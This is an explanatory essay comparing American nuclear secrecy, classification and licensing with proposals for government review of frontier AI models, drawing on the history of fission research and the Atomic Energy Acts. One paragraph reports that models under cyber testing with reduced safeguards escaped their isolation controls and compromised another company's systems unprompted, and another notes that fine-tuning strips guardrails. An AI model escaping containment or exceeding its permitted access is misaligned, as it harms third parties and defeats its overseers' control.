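# Nuclear Secrecy and Licensing as a Precedent for Government Review of Frontier AI

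## What is being compared when AI is set beside nuclear technology?

Nuclear technology uses energy and radiation from the nuclei of atoms in power stations, hospitals and bombs. Much of the same science underlies all three uses, so since the 1940s governments have kept parts of it secret, licensed the plants that rely on it and reviewed what crosses their borders. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar difficulty, and people who want governments to examine the most capable AI systems often look to nuclear controls as a model. The comparison is now "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* in War on the Rocks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on it.

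People who compare AI to nuclear technology mean different things by "nuclear". In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race to build AI "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. He meant a crash effort, not restraint. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recounts both proposals. For government review of AI, the useful part of the nuclear record is the controls that developed because the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful uses.

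### Fission and enrichment

Uranium occurs in nature mainly as two isotopes, variants of the same element that differ slightly in mass. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of the lighter isotope, uranium-235 (U-235), the nucleus readily splits. This process, called fission, releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If, on average, at least one of those neutrons splits another U-235 nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. A reactor holds the reaction steady and draws off the heat, while in a bomb the reaction grows uncontrolled in a tiny fraction of a second. The heavier isotope, uranium-238 (U-238), absorbs too many neutrons without splitting to sustain a chain reaction on its own. In weapons control, fissile material means uranium or plutonium that can sustain the reaction, and it is the scarce ingredient of a bomb.

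Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is U-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent, according to *Uranium Enrichment* by the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, and weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent. Enrichment raises this share. U-235 and the heavier U-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass. It turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, where the U-238 drifts outward and leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in U-235. Because each centrifuge has such a small effect, operators connect hundreds or thousands of them, each passing its richer gas to the next.

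"Precisely the same machines" can make reactor fuel or weapon material, the Federation of American Scientists warns in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*. A plant that makes only reactor fuel has also done most of the work of making weapon material. Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven are U-235 and 993 are U-238. A plant must remove about 860 of the U-238 atoms to reach 5 percent U-235 for reactor fuel, but only about 130 more to reach 93 percent for weapons. Real plants also lose some U-235. The physicist John Holdren does the full calculation in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) and finds that 71 percent of the separation work for weapon-grade uranium is complete at the 5 percent stage.

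Reactors provide a second route to bomb material. Some of the U-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which is also fissile, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. A government that wants to keep a nuclear programme civilian therefore has to monitor both uranium enrichment and what happens to the spent fuel.

Nuclear technology differs from AI in having a physical quantity, uranium enrichment, that an inspector can measure and that both sides of a dispute can accept as relevant. Uranium enriched to 5 percent can fuel a reactor but not a bomb. The lower the enrichment, the more uranium a chain reaction needs, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, in *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), notes that the amount soon becomes impractical for a weapon. Klyman and Piliero conclude from facts like these that nuclear technology has "hard lines"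 between peaceful and military use, and that AI has none. The first half of that claim is too strong. They treat bomb-grade enrichment as having no peaceful purpose, but the Center points out that some research reactors use 90 percent fuel to make medical isotopes. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, adds that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreement about where the line lay. Even the IAEA's boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, 20 percent, is a definition that people agreed on.

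### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier AI model is a computer program built around an enormous set of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, and software adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's outputs. The final weights contain the results of training, so anyone with a copy and enough chips to run the model can use it without paying to train it again.

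Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so customers send in questions and get back answers. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Klyman and Piliero stress that very little can stop a model from spreading after its open release, and that users can cheaply remove its guardrails by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new data. A developer who sells access can cut off a customer who misuses the model, but cannot cut off someone who has downloaded published weights.

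A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The category moves, since a model at the frontier this year will be ordinary before long, and anyone drafting a law needs something firmer. American drafters have tried several yardsticks:

- In 2024 four senators proposed federal oversight limited to the most advanced models, those "still yet to be developed", in the words of Senator Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.
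- Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs chose money. Their ATOMIC Act, as KDXU reports in *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, would cover any company whose spending on AI development had reached $2 billion within five years.
- Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, on the basis of classified tests of their ability in cyber operations.

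Spending is easy to count but only loosely related to what a model can do. A test measures dangerous skills more directly, but only the skills it covers. Neither measure is accepted the way nuclear inspectors accept the percentage of U-235, and much of the later argument about licensing AI returns to the lack of such a measure.

Computer security gives the clearest case of dual use in AI. According to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the most advanced models can find previously unknown flaws in software and write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Defenders want to find flaws so that they can be repaired, and may also want an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Attackers can use the same flaws and exploits to break in. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the same capabilities serve both sides.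 In biology, Klyman and Piliero suggest that a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

An AI model resembles a centrifuge plant, but it does not have to change to serve a harmful purpose. An operator who switches from reactor fuel to weapon material must rearrange the plant or run the product through again, and the resulting uranium is measurably different. A model can serve a defender and an attacker in the same minute with the same weights, so examining the weights alone would not reveal which customer had used them. The two uses differ in the request and in what the person does with the answer. A government that wants to separate good use from bad therefore has to look at users, or decide in advance that a capability is too dangerous to offer widely.

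Models can also do damage that no user asked for. OpenAI reports that during cyber tests it ran with reduced safeguards, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target it. Stored uranium is also hazardous, but it does not act to escape containment. Because the incident happened during a developer's testing, a government review just before public release would have come too late to prevent it.

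### Four objects of control

Nuclear controls act on four kinds of thing, and writers on AI have found a counterpart for each.

| Object of control | In the nuclear field | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Weapon designs, sensitive enrichment methods | Research findings; a model's outputs |
| Facilities | Reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants | Training a model; releasing it |
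| Materials | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Exports | Equipment, fuel and know-how sent abroad | Weights sent abroad; access given to foreign users |

*Information.* An AI laboratory's unpublished training method is a conventional secret, known to people who can keep it or disclose it. A model's outputs are harder to classify, because the model may generate a dangerous answer that nobody has ever written down, for a user the developer has never met. The ATOMIC Act is aimed at this second problem and would have the Department of Energy's national laboratories test whether AI systems can generate sensitive nuclear information. Secrecy among researchers would not prevent such outputs, nor would filtering outputs keep a training method from a rival.

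A regulator can license a reactor because it stays in one place and its operator runs it for decades. Training a frontier model is somewhat similar, since it takes a great many chips working together under one developer's control. Releasing the model is less like running a reactor. If the developer sells access, an inspector could still visit its servers and a regulator could order them shut down. But once the developer publishes the weights, the model can run wherever someone has copied it, and a regulator can no longer hold a single operator to a licence. War on the Rocks cites two experts who see no nuclear-weapons equivalent to the public release of a powerful general-purpose capability.

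Both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, a part of the analogy that Klyman and Piliero accept although they are otherwise critical of it. Few states can enrich uranium on an industrial scale, and few organisations have the chips to train an advanced model. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But removing the fissile material from a bomb disarms it, whereas a finished model no longer needs the chips that trained it. Taking away a developer's chips would stop its next training run, but every existing copy of its last model would still be usable on somebody else's hardware.

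Nuclear exports such as reactors, fuel and centrifuges are bulky, and intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing when they cross a border. An AI model's weights are a file, so their export is harder to detect. Foreign access is harder still to detect, because a customer abroad can query a model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The categories also overlap here, because advanced chips are both the "material" of AI and an export that the United States restricts.

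### Secrecy and review

All four rows of the table involve two powers: deciding who may know something (secrecy) and deciding who must approve something before it goes ahead (review). Governments apply both to nuclear technology, and people who talk about treating AI "like nuclear" often do not specify which they want.

Secrecy usually works through classification, a legal act or rule that bars people without authorisation from seeing information. Review usually works through licences and permits, for which an applicant describes what it intends to do and an authority agrees, refuses or sets conditions. Either can exist without the other. A company needs a licence to operate a power reactor even though the basic workings are in textbooks, and a weapon design stays classified even when nobody has applied to build anything. The two can also conflict, because reviewers need information and secrecy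 limits how many people may have it. A secret review may still be thorough, but outsiders cannot judge whether it was.

American policy in 2026 mixes the two in several ways. In the June order, President Trump told agencies to develop a classified benchmark and to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government's tests are therefore secret, but the order expressly creates no mandatory licence or preclearance. By the beginning of August the White House had completed the arrangement but kept its terms confidential, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its new model, Astra, for review. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or disclose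 who took part.

Two proposals from November would move policy towards compulsory review. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, which MeriTalk describes in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to submit certain models to the NSA before release and generally to carry out the agency's recommendations. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated without a named issuer, presents its approach as treating AI the way America already treats nuclear materials. It borrows from the review side of the nuclear precedent, with federal examiners stationed inside the companies and a scale of hazard levels published by the government.

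## How did secrecy in nuclear research begin?

Physicists imposed secrecy on nuclear research before any government asked them to. In 1939 a few of them tried to stop their colleagues from publishing results on fission, and in 1940 they set up a committee to review papers before journals printed them. The US government later imposed its own controls, which covered people as well as papers.

### Szilard's campaign

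Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began to worry about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone had found a nucleus that could sustain one. Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy and suspected that he wanted money from the patent. They also thought his reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

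Szilard had moved to New York by the time news of fission reached him in January 1939. He told Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that fission work should stay secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought the cautious course was to assume it would happen.

Nobody yet knew whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, that publishing the answer might help certain governments build bombs. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any steps to limit publication. No cable had come by March, when the French announced in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their own papers to the *Physical Review* the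 day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publishing them.

Szilard believed there was still something to protect, because the number of neutrons per fission had not been published. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller scheme. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the editors would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

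Joliot-Curie refused, cabling in early April, "My opinion is to publish now." He believed in open science, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They feared that rivals would publish first, making it harder for them to raise money for research on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia University. An American news release had persuaded them that the secret was already out, although the experiment it described concerned a harmless side effect of fission. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of 1945, Smyth blames the refusal on a letter that the *Physical Review* received before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

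On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the note convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began supporting research. Newspapers covered it too, and Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes a *New York Times* headline of 30 April, "Scientists Say Bit of Uranium Could Wreck New York."

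### The Breit committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish such work. Szilard pressed the new federal committee on uranium to act, and even suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications before they had established their reputations. The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

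Szilard had already begun. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper on a reactor made of uranium and carbon and asked for a delay. In a letter on the notepaper of the American Institute of Physics (1940), the editor, John Tate, promised to hold the manuscript until Szilard released it. Three more results stayed out of print that spring:

- a doctoral thesis by Herbert Anderson on how uranium absorbs neutrons;
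- a measurement by Anderson and Fermi of how much carbon absorbs;
- a paper in which Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that reactors would turn U-238 into plutonium, then still unnamed.

This arrangement relied on authors to recognise dangerous results, and they did not always do so. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process Turner had predicted but had not connected their work with fission. The letter drew protests from as far away as Britain.

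Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, whom Szilard and Eugene Wigner had won over in long conversations, found a way to make review systematic. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he proposed censorship at a meeting of its research arm, the National Research Council. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the start of June. The Council appointed a committee on publications and put Breit in charge of the part that dealt with uranium. Breit recalled in an interview, the American Institute of Physics' *Gregory Breit* (1975), that his group officially covered isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium. It worked as follows:

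1. A journal editor who received a paper relating to fission sent it to Breit's group before printing it.
2. Breit posted it to other physicists for comment. He had written to Fermi, Wigner and Harold Urey, among others, to involve them.
3. If the reviewers found the paper innocuous, the journal could print it. If they found it sensitive, they withheld it and sent copies to a limited number of researchers.
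4. The author kept the claim to priority. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

No law backed any of this, and the reviewers had no security clearances. Szilard was not one of them because, as Breit remembered it, there was some prejudice against him. Within a few weeks, according to Weart, the group controlled everything American physicists published on fission. He does not say how many papers it reviewed or withheld.

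Secrecy required only a few people to agree. In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing the decisive neutron experiment, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. Both facts had also helped Szilard, but his plan needed every laboratory's consent, and one refused. By June 1940 France was collapsing and its physicists were no longer competing to publish. Breit could also write to editors as the chairman of an Academy committee, whereas Szilard had written as a private person. Above all, American scientists had changed their minds about the danger. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

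AI researchers who have studied the episode disagree about its value. Hatz cites a 2015 study by Grace, who judged Szilard's success limited or ambiguous at best but thought his efforts probably helped later censorship develop. Szilard's own plan failed, but its main method, delaying printing while preserving priority, worked when Breit's review adopted it.

### What the silence about graphite achieved

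The carbon measurement is the withheld result that historians most often credit with affecting the war. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split U-235 more readily, but absorbs very few of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare isotope of hydrogen. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's tendency to absorb neutrons at 3.0 millibarns, low enough to make graphite look promising. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure quiet, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually made the same request.

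In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured neutron absorption in German graphite in Heidelberg and got 7.5 millibarns for carbon. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate 7.8 at most, and Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart wrote in 1976 that the course of the war might conceivably have changed if the Americans had published their figure. Quist makes a milder version of this claim in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*.

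*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) draws on the German reports to reject the idea that a blunder by Bothe misled the programme. His figure for carbon's neutron absorption was too high, but his graphite was unsuitable anyway. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber, and was less pure than any graphite Fermi's team considered. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reported the boron within months. The German army knew of it when it reviewed the project in February 1942, and judged that nobody could in practice make purer carbon. Germany's best graphite had relied on American petroleum coke, which stopped arriving in January 1940, and the steel industry was short of coke of any kind.

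Success with graphite depended on good coke in America too. The Speer Carbon Company found an exceptionally pure supply in Pennsylvania, and in May 1942 a test assembly of graphite made from it came within half a percent of a self-sustaining reaction. Park and colleagues add that Fermi's measurement of 3.0 almost certainly resulted from experimental error, though it is close to the modern value of 3.2. A repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

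Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, had estimated 3.0 millibarns for pure carbon in 1939. Publication of the same figure from Columbia would have suggested to the Germans that Bothe's high reading came from impurities, but they would still have lacked the coke they needed. Park and colleagues were examining Bothe's supposed mistake, not the effect of withholding the paper, so their work does not settle what German physicists would have done with the figure. It does make it hard to argue that secrecy denied Germany a graphite reactor. Secrecy may also have held back the British, who followed the lead of French physicists who had escaped to England and preferred heavy water. Weart thinks the Columbia result could have led them to a different approach.

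### Flerov and the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Breit's reviewers could keep a result out of a journal, but a specialist could still see that the whole subject had disappeared. The Americans had not hidden the censorship either. TIME reported during the war that the Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice.

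It is unclear whether Flerov's letter would have made a difference by itself, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Moscow also had spies, and Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached the Soviet government in October 1941. Officials did nothing with it at first. Stalin ordered a study of the bomb in September 1942, after separate information arrived about German work.

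Open publication had helped Soviet physicists as well. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, relying heavily on a paper Rudolf Peierls had published in a Cambridge journal. Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it.

### From withheld papers to compartments

Controlling journals was not enough to protect a project that needed factories and thousands of workers. In June 1940, as Breit's review was starting, President Roosevelt approved the National Defense Research Committee, through which civilian scientists would work on weapons. Many military officers doubted that academics could keep secrets. The scientists who led the committee therefore required oaths and secrecy pledges and adopted compartmentalisation, under which each person received only the classified information needed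 for a particular task. Quist points out that scientists later blamed the army for this rule, although civilians had introduced it. The committee's secretary came to think that such rigid compartments had been unnecessary, though they had probably made the armed services more willing to share information.

Government sponsorship ended the period of self-restraint. A physicist could have ignored Breit's request and published, with some damage to their reputation, but access to work on the government's project required official clearance. The Army took charge of the bomb in June 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who ran what became the Manhattan Project, applied compartmentalisation strictly. Breit's group had withheld results from outsiders but sent them to selected researchers, whereas Groves's rules also kept results from colleagues.

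Groves backed the rules with background checks, wiretaps, code names and press censorship, according to a *Los Angeles Review of Books* review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*. Roughly half a million people worked on the project during the war. Harry Truman did not learn about the bomb until 12 days after he became president. By then, Soviet spies had told Stalin more than Truman knew.

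Compartmentalisation also hindered the work. Quist knows of at least one significant delay, and the Los Alamos laboratory needed elaborate protocols to exchange information with its counterpart in Chicago. He also reports an allegation that compartmentalisation nearly caused an accidental chain reaction at a uranium separation plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. People there who did not know the material could start a chain reaction were less likely to notice the danger.

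### The Smyth Report

After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Truman announced what the weapon was and where the United States had made it, but said that the government would not yet reveal the technical processes used to make it. Within days Groves authorised the release of a report by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth that explained much of the science. Smyth included the conclusion, reached in June 1940, that a chain reaction would probably be easiest to achieve with graphite and uranium, the line of work that Szilard and Pegram had tried to keep secret.

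Groves could release the physics with little risk because another country would still have to solve the industrial problems of making a bomb. People who had worked on the project could now talk about what Smyth had printed in the official account, but the rest remained secret. Scientists and soldiers had set that limit during the war, and Congress wrote a much stricter one into law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

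## How does US law make nuclear information secret from the moment it exists?

US law defines a category of nuclear information called Restricted Data. Anything that fits the definition is secret as soon as somebody produces it, without any official decision, and stays secret until an official decides it can be released. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force. A five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), administered the system until 1975. A short-lived successor then ran it until the Department of Energy (DOE) took over in 1977.

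### What counts as Restricted Data

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the 1946 law called for free dissemination of basic scientific information and would have let the new commission restrict only "related technical information". Richard Hewlett, the DOE's chief historian, recounts the bill's revision in an essay printed in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Early in 1946 the public learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. The secretary of war, Robert Patterson, told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not stop private persons from passing on military information they had discovered themselves. The senators also found no workable way to separate scientific from technical information. In April they dropped the distinction and changed the section's title from "Dissemination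 of Information" to "Control of Information".

As rewritten in 1954, the definition covers "all data" on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The 1946 version was almost the same, but it did not mention weapon design and used "fissionable material" and "power" where the later Act uses "special nuclear material" and "energy".

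The third subject extends secrecy well beyond bombs. In the early 1950s, an engineer's original idea for a power reactor was Restricted Data, just as a weapon design was, unless the AEC had already released that topic. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained to Congress in 1957 that outsiders dared to publish only what they knew to be stale.

In 1954 Congress loosened the system without narrowing the definition of secret nuclear information. President Eisenhower wanted American companies to develop nuclear power and friendly countries to share in it. The 1946 Act had encouraged the AEC to spread technical information to promote scientific progress. The 1954 Act added industrial progress and public understanding as goals, and made declassification easier.

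### Secrecy without a stamp

A presidential executive order governs most American government secrets, such as war plans and diplomatic reports. Under it, information is unclassified until an official with classification authority decides that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

Quist explains that the government has no power to make information Restricted Data, only to release it from the category. A stamp on a document warns the reader, but the contents would be just as secret without it, so someone can write down Restricted Data without knowing it. Officials still have to judge whether a new finding fits the definition, which leaves them more discretion than the phrase "born secret" suggests.

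The two systems also treat private research differently. President Carter's 1978 executive order barred officials from classifying the results of private research that drew on no classified information, unless the government acquired a property interest in them. The Atomic Energy Act has no such exception.

From 1947 the AEC assumed that information was born secret, although it did not use the phrase. In 1953 its director of classification, James Beckerley, told Congress that information on power reactors was "'born' classified". Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, asked Congress to reverse the presumption, so that atomic data would be "born free" unless it concerned weapons or another category Congress specified, or the AEC found a positive reason to keep it secret. A panel advising Congress made a similar proposal in 1956. The AEC objected that this would let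 the military decide which reactor technology stayed classified. It also pointed out that later discoveries in a subject it had declassified were not born secret. Congress did not change the definition.

Criminal penalties depend on who discloses the information and why. Under the 1954 Act, anyone who disclosed Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment. A private person also commits an offence by disclosing it with reason to believe it will be used to injure the country. A government employee or contractor who knowingly gave it to an unauthorised person faced a fine of $2,500, whatever the motive. The Act also allows the attorney general to ask a court for an injunction, as the government did against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979.

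### From creation to release

If a chemist at a government laboratory had measured a property of plutonium in 1950, the result would have been Restricted Data at once. To find out how to handle it, the laboratory would have consulted a classification guide, a document that lists subjects and states whether each is classified and at what level. The guides began as rules for deciding what the Manhattan Project could release.

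Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* describes how scientists drew up those rules. While preparing the Smyth Report, Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to General Groves, had already tested information by asking whether 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a general policy, and Tolman assembled a committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence.

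The committee thought there were probably good reasons to keep much scientific information closely controlled if war was likely within five or ten years. But it warned that doing so would weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty. Its reasons for releasing information included:

- the advancement of science or technology, military or otherwise;
- the fact that people outside the project already largely knew it;
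- the ease with which others could obtain it by theory or minor experiments.

The committee weighed harm to military security, the American position in international talks and the government's patents as reasons against release. It considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release, but decided that this was not a proper criterion.

It then sorted the project's subjects into those to release immediately, those that might be released and those to keep secret. President Truman approved the policy, and Groves had it turned into the first declassification guide, dated 30 March 1946. Each reviewer received only the parts of the guide he needed for his work. The director of the laboratory that had produced a document and a specialist reviewer both examined it, and a senior reviewer settled any disagreement. By the end of 1946 the reviewers had declassified about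 500 documents.

At first the army would release only what the guide specifically listed as unclassified. Several scientists protested that the committee had meant to leave details to the reviewers' judgment, and the army gave way. A guide that lists every permitted fact is easy to enforce, but new research keeps producing facts that nobody has listed.

The AEC later opened whole fields as well as single documents. In August 1948 it lifted restrictions on mathematics, instruments and all research in the physical and biological sciences that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements, such as uranium and plutonium. Laboratory directors could then release reports in these fields on their own authority if they found no Restricted Data in them. More than half of the technical papers that AEC laboratories published in 1949 came out this way. The chemist's plutonium result would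 still have needed formal declassification.

To see Restricted Data, a person needs a security clearance and a work-related reason. After the 1954 Act, the AEC introduced a limited "L" clearance, which required a less thorough background check than the full "Q" clearance and allowed access only to the lowest level of classified atomic information. In April 1955 it also began issuing access permits to companies that wanted Restricted Data for civilian business. Permit holders had to follow the AEC's security rules.

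Congress loosened the legal test for declassification in 1954. Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could release data only if publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". That was hard to satisfy, because almost any technical fact might give an adversary some help. The 1954 Act permits release if publication poses no "undue risk", so officials can accept a small risk for a larger benefit. For example, they can publish a report on reactor fuel corrosion that would help American power companies a great deal and a foreign plutonium programme only slightly.

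By 1950, before Congress changed the test, the AEC was already asking whether a release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. The larger change came after 1954, when the government wanted a civilian nuclear industry. The AEC began declassifying most civilian reactor technology in April 1955, and the DOE later stated that all information on civilian nuclear power was declassified by 1959. By January 1960 nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium was also unclassified, although weapons programmes use it as well. At the end of 1972, only weapons, the naval propulsion programme and the separation of certain isotopes were still classified to any significant extent.

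The Department of Energy (DOE) has listed these decisions in *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001). It described the list as a historical record and directed officials to use classification guides for actual decisions. The next edition, the 169-page RDD-8, is dated January 2002. The DOE marked it for official use only but released it after a Freedom of Information Act request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*. One entry shows that in 2001 the DOE declassified the fact that manufacturers make gas-centrifuge rotors on mandrels, which are shaping tools. A separate *Declassification Determination* released the design of a support rod used in American centrifuges. Decisions can therefore be extremely narrow, releasing one fact about a machine without releasing the rest of its design.

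Members of the public can request the release of Restricted Data and appeal the decision under rules that the Department of Energy (2018) revised, effective January 2019. Independent research can also weaken the case for secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the release of some historical centrifuge data partly to such research.

### Related categories

*Formerly Restricted Data* is still classified, despite its name. It mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as stockpile numbers and storage locations. The DOE and the Defense Department move it out of the Restricted Data category so that people with military clearances can see it. In 2011 the energy secretary, Steven Chu, asked Congress for the power to move some of it back into Restricted Data because it included sensitive weapon designs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of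 Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*.

*Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* covers some unclassified details of nuclear defence facilities, their security and weapons. Congress created the category in 1981. By then officials regretted some earlier declassifications, and India's 1974 nuclear explosion had added to their concern. Quist notes that the DOE's regulations apply the category only to government information.

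Inventors have a separate duty to inform the government. The 1954 Act gave anyone who made an invention useful in atomic energy 90 days to report it to the AEC or apply for a patent. It also required the Patent Office to tell the AEC about patent applications for such inventions. Nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in an atomic weapon. In 1979 the Patent Office opened 25 applications from the Manhattan Project that officials had kept sealed for decades. The DOE abandoned all of them, and their contents remained Restricted Data.

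### Did Congress mean to cover private work?

The phrase "all data" does not specify whose data. In July 1947, Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to the AEC that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, government-sponsored or not. He admitted that applying the law to private work was difficult, and suggested that Congress might add the words "whatever the source or origin". The AEC forwarded his letter to Congress, which did not act on it.

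During the 1950s the AEC avoided the question of whether the law covered privately produced information, because every company handling Restricted Data had a contract or a permit and had already agreed to the AEC's rules. The question became urgent when companies began their own research. In 1964 the AEC's staff drafted a regulation, Part 26, that would require a permit to share privately produced Restricted Data. The draft stated that the law covered information from any person, even one who had never taken part in a government atomic programme.

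Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that the Act gave the AEC control over private data. He told the AEC in 1965 that such control would have been a drastic step, and that he would have expected Congress to mention it where the Act explains its other domestic controls. He accepted that the definition of Restricted Data and the criminal penalties could be read to include private data. But the Act required contractors and licence applicants to promise in writing to protect Restricted Data, which suggested to him that the AEC had no power to control anyone else's data.

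The AEC's lawyer, Franklin Parks, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit". But he replied that Congress had written the law in 1946 amid intense public concern about protecting the secret of the bomb, and that its provisions made sense only when read together. The Justice Department eventually accepted the draft on condition that the AEC remove references to criminal penalties.

When the AEC published the proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the definition "fragile support" for limiting private citizens' rights so severely. It argued that Congress had never considered the issue because important private research began only after the 1954 Act. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the House report reprints, adds that Congress refused the AEC's request to delete a clause barring the agency from controlling information beyond its legal powers. She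 finds considerable evidence that Congress thought of Restricted Data as information the government owned and controlled.

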